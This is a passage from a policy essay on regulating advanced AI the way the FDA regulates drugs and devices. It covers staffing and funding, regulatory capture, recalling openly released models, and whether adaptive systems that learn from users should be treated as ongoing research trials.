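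Finding the developers should be easier than controlling them. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that few companies can do it, and the owners of large data centers can see it happening. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this may not last, because better methods reduce the cost and other people can improve a model after its release. Developers may also move to countries with weaker rules.

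### Staff who can judge the answers

The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the FDA's workforce at about 18,000 and its budget at $8 billion. The Federal Trade Commission, whose consumer protection and competition laws have made up most of US AI regulation, had a budget of $430 million in 2023 to cover AI and the rest of the economy. Banks get much closer attention, with more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

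An AI regulator could start smaller than the FDA because it would have far fewer companies to watch. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites Britain's nuclear regulator, which has about 700 staff and £90 million a year. Finding expertise is a bigger obstacle than finding enough staff. The people who best understand advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, and an agency that hires or consults them may come to see things as the industry does. The FDA still has this problem after more than a century. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over five years. In AI, according to the AI Now Institute, an agency might also have to rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to test models, even though it would regulate those companies.

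The two institutes differ on who should pay. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory industry fees, partly to keep the regulator independent. The AI Now Institute regards the FDA's fees as a weakness, because the agency negotiates them with the companies it reviews and reports to them on how it spends the money. If Congress set a fixed levy without negotiating it with companies, the levy would provide the money without giving them that influence.

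Critics on the right worry about the opposite kind of capture. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that politicians dislike, and that this risk is especially high for a product that can create speech. It also distrusts the White House's June 2026 executive order, under which the government evaluates advanced models before release. The order describes this process as voluntary and not as a licensing system.

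A government that can shut down a chatbot could use that power to silence the chatbot's criticism of the government. This objection deserves weight, but it applies much more to a power to stop a model than to a power to order a study. An order to study how often a model gives dangerous medical advice leaves the model running, and anyone can read the question and judge whether it is fair. The best protection against abuse of the power to stop a model is a narrow legal test, written reasons and a judge who reviews the order within days.

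### Stopping a system that people have already copied

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it or restore an earlier version within a day. But once the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and can often remove its safeguards. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the parameters, but existing copies will keep working.

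The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes compelling developers, businesses that use a model and websites that host it to restrict, suspend or retire the model if it proves harmful. Suppose that cloud companies account for 95% of the use of an openly released model and that all of them remove it. Harm from bad medical advice should then fall by about 95%, a reduction few device recalls achieve. But if the model helps people make biological weapons, the outcome depends on whether any of the remaining users wants to make one, and people with bad intentions are the most likely to have kept a copy.

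For the most dangerous abilities, then, a regulator's last chance to act is before the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Approval before release is easiest to defend here, even for someone who opposes it for ordinary products. The critics' objection about delay is also somewhat weaker, because a developer could offer the model from its own computers while the regulator decided whether to allow publication.

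### Whether learning from users is a continuing trial

A developer that assigns versions to its users at random is running an experiment on them. Some philosophers argue that a medical system learning from its patients does something similar every day, and that the law should treat those patients as research subjects. If the philosophers are right, regulators' powers over trials should apply for as long as the system keeps learning.

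The main argument for classifying a medical AI system's learning during use as research comes from Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* They start from the Belmont Report, a classic statement of US research ethics, which defines medical practice as work meant solely to benefit the patient and research as work meant to produce knowledge that applies more generally. Most people would call it research when a developer first trains a model on patients' data. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that learning during use is also research, because it continues the same process. A patient would usually get the same benefit from a copy that did not learn from their data, which suggests that the learning is meant to benefit other people.

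They add that the manufacturer's interests can conflict with the patient's. A company whose product improves with use may encourage doctors to use it on patients who don't need it, especially patients with rare conditions, whose data is the most valuable. The system may also learn a false pattern, or lose an old ability as it gains a new one. Even an improvement can be dangerous if doctors don't adjust how much they trust the system.

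On this view, an ethics board should review the learning, and patients should normally give written consent, although the board could waive consent or accept it in spoken form if the risk was low. Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only to serve the patient who uses it. The iLet insulin software would qualify if its adjustments for one user never changed another user's device.

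They argue that a hospital can't avoid this conclusion by calling the learning "quality improvement", which often needs no ethics review. Quality improvement aims at better care in a particular place, whereas the learning in these systems is usually meant to help treat patients elsewhere. They also reject the comparison with surgeons, who often try new techniques outside formal trials, because surgeons do so in the hope of helping the patient on the table.

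*How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a different comparison from Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, who would treat an adaptive system as a trainee supervised by senior doctors. Nobody asks patients to join a study because a junior doctor will learn from treating them. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that learning alone makes something research. It is less convincing on the conflict of interest, because the manufacturer, unlike a trainee, has no duty to the patient.

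### Protocol, subjects and stopping rule

Sparrow and colleagues write only about medicine. Anyone extending their view to a chatbot that learns from its users would have to identify what corresponds to the parts of a trial.

The protocol is the easiest part to carry over. A document like a change plan could specify which conversations the chatbot learns from, what may change and which tests it must keep passing. But a trial ends once its question is answered, while a product may keep learning for as long as it is sold. A board could treat each three months of learning as a separate study with its own question and report.

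Deciding who the subjects are is harder. If a chatbot learns from Monday's users and gives worse advice on Tuesday, the risk falls on Tuesday's users, and consent from Monday's users does not protect them. People who never use the system may also bear the risk, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool that learns. Nobody can ask for their consent in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

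The stopping rule needs a measure, a limit and someone independent with the authority to act. It could be milder than in an ordinary trial, because a regulator could stop the learning and leave the last version that passed its tests in service. Users would then lose only future improvements. Such a hold would do the company little harm, so a regulator could reasonably impose it on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw the product.

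### Where the view proves too much

If learning from users is enough to make a product a trial, then many products are trials. Spam filters learn from the messages that people mark as junk, and carmakers redesign brakes after studying crashes. Limiting the rule to continuous learning would not help much, because a company that retrains its model on users' conversations once a month does the same thing to those users as one that retrains every night.

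The ordinary rules for trials also wouldn't work for a product on sale. The FDA does not let a company charge more than its costs during a trial, so a chatbot in a permanent trial couldn't make a profit. Its developer would probably stop it from learning instead, and a locked model that grows less accurate as the world changes isn't necessarily safer.

Consent would protect AI users less than it seems to, because hundreds of millions of them would click "agree" without reading, as they already do. The choice is more meaningful in a hospital. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* suggests that it is important for patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination to know whether a system is locked.

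Sparrow and Hatherley had already studied how copies of one system can diverge in performance, in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. A manufacturer can prevent this by training every copy on pooled data, but the shared model may then serve an unusual group of patients worse than before. Sparrow and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify asking people to take part in research that is likely to make their own care worse. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out many updates that help most patients, including updates to locked models.

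A narrower version of the view avoids most of these problems. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting only some devices learn, treating their learning as research, and then giving the results to the rest. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes letting systems keep learning inside a trial, where researchers can compare the systems' patients with a control group. It also accepts that systems could learn outside trials, but warns that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or systems that act with no human involved. *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021) adds that if a learning device is acceptable only because someone monitors it continuously, regulation has to become stronger.

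Outside medicine, the narrower version would exempt spam filters and cover deliberate experiments that could seriously hurt people. Suppose a company wants to know whether a more affectionate chatbot keeps teenagers talking for longer, and gives it to 100,000 of them chosen at random. The company is trying to learn something for its own benefit, while the teenagers gain little and some could become dependent on the chatbot. An outside board should review the plan before the experiment starts, and the company should ask the teenagers and their parents for consent. A hold would also be simple, because the company could return all 100,000 to the ordinary version the same day.
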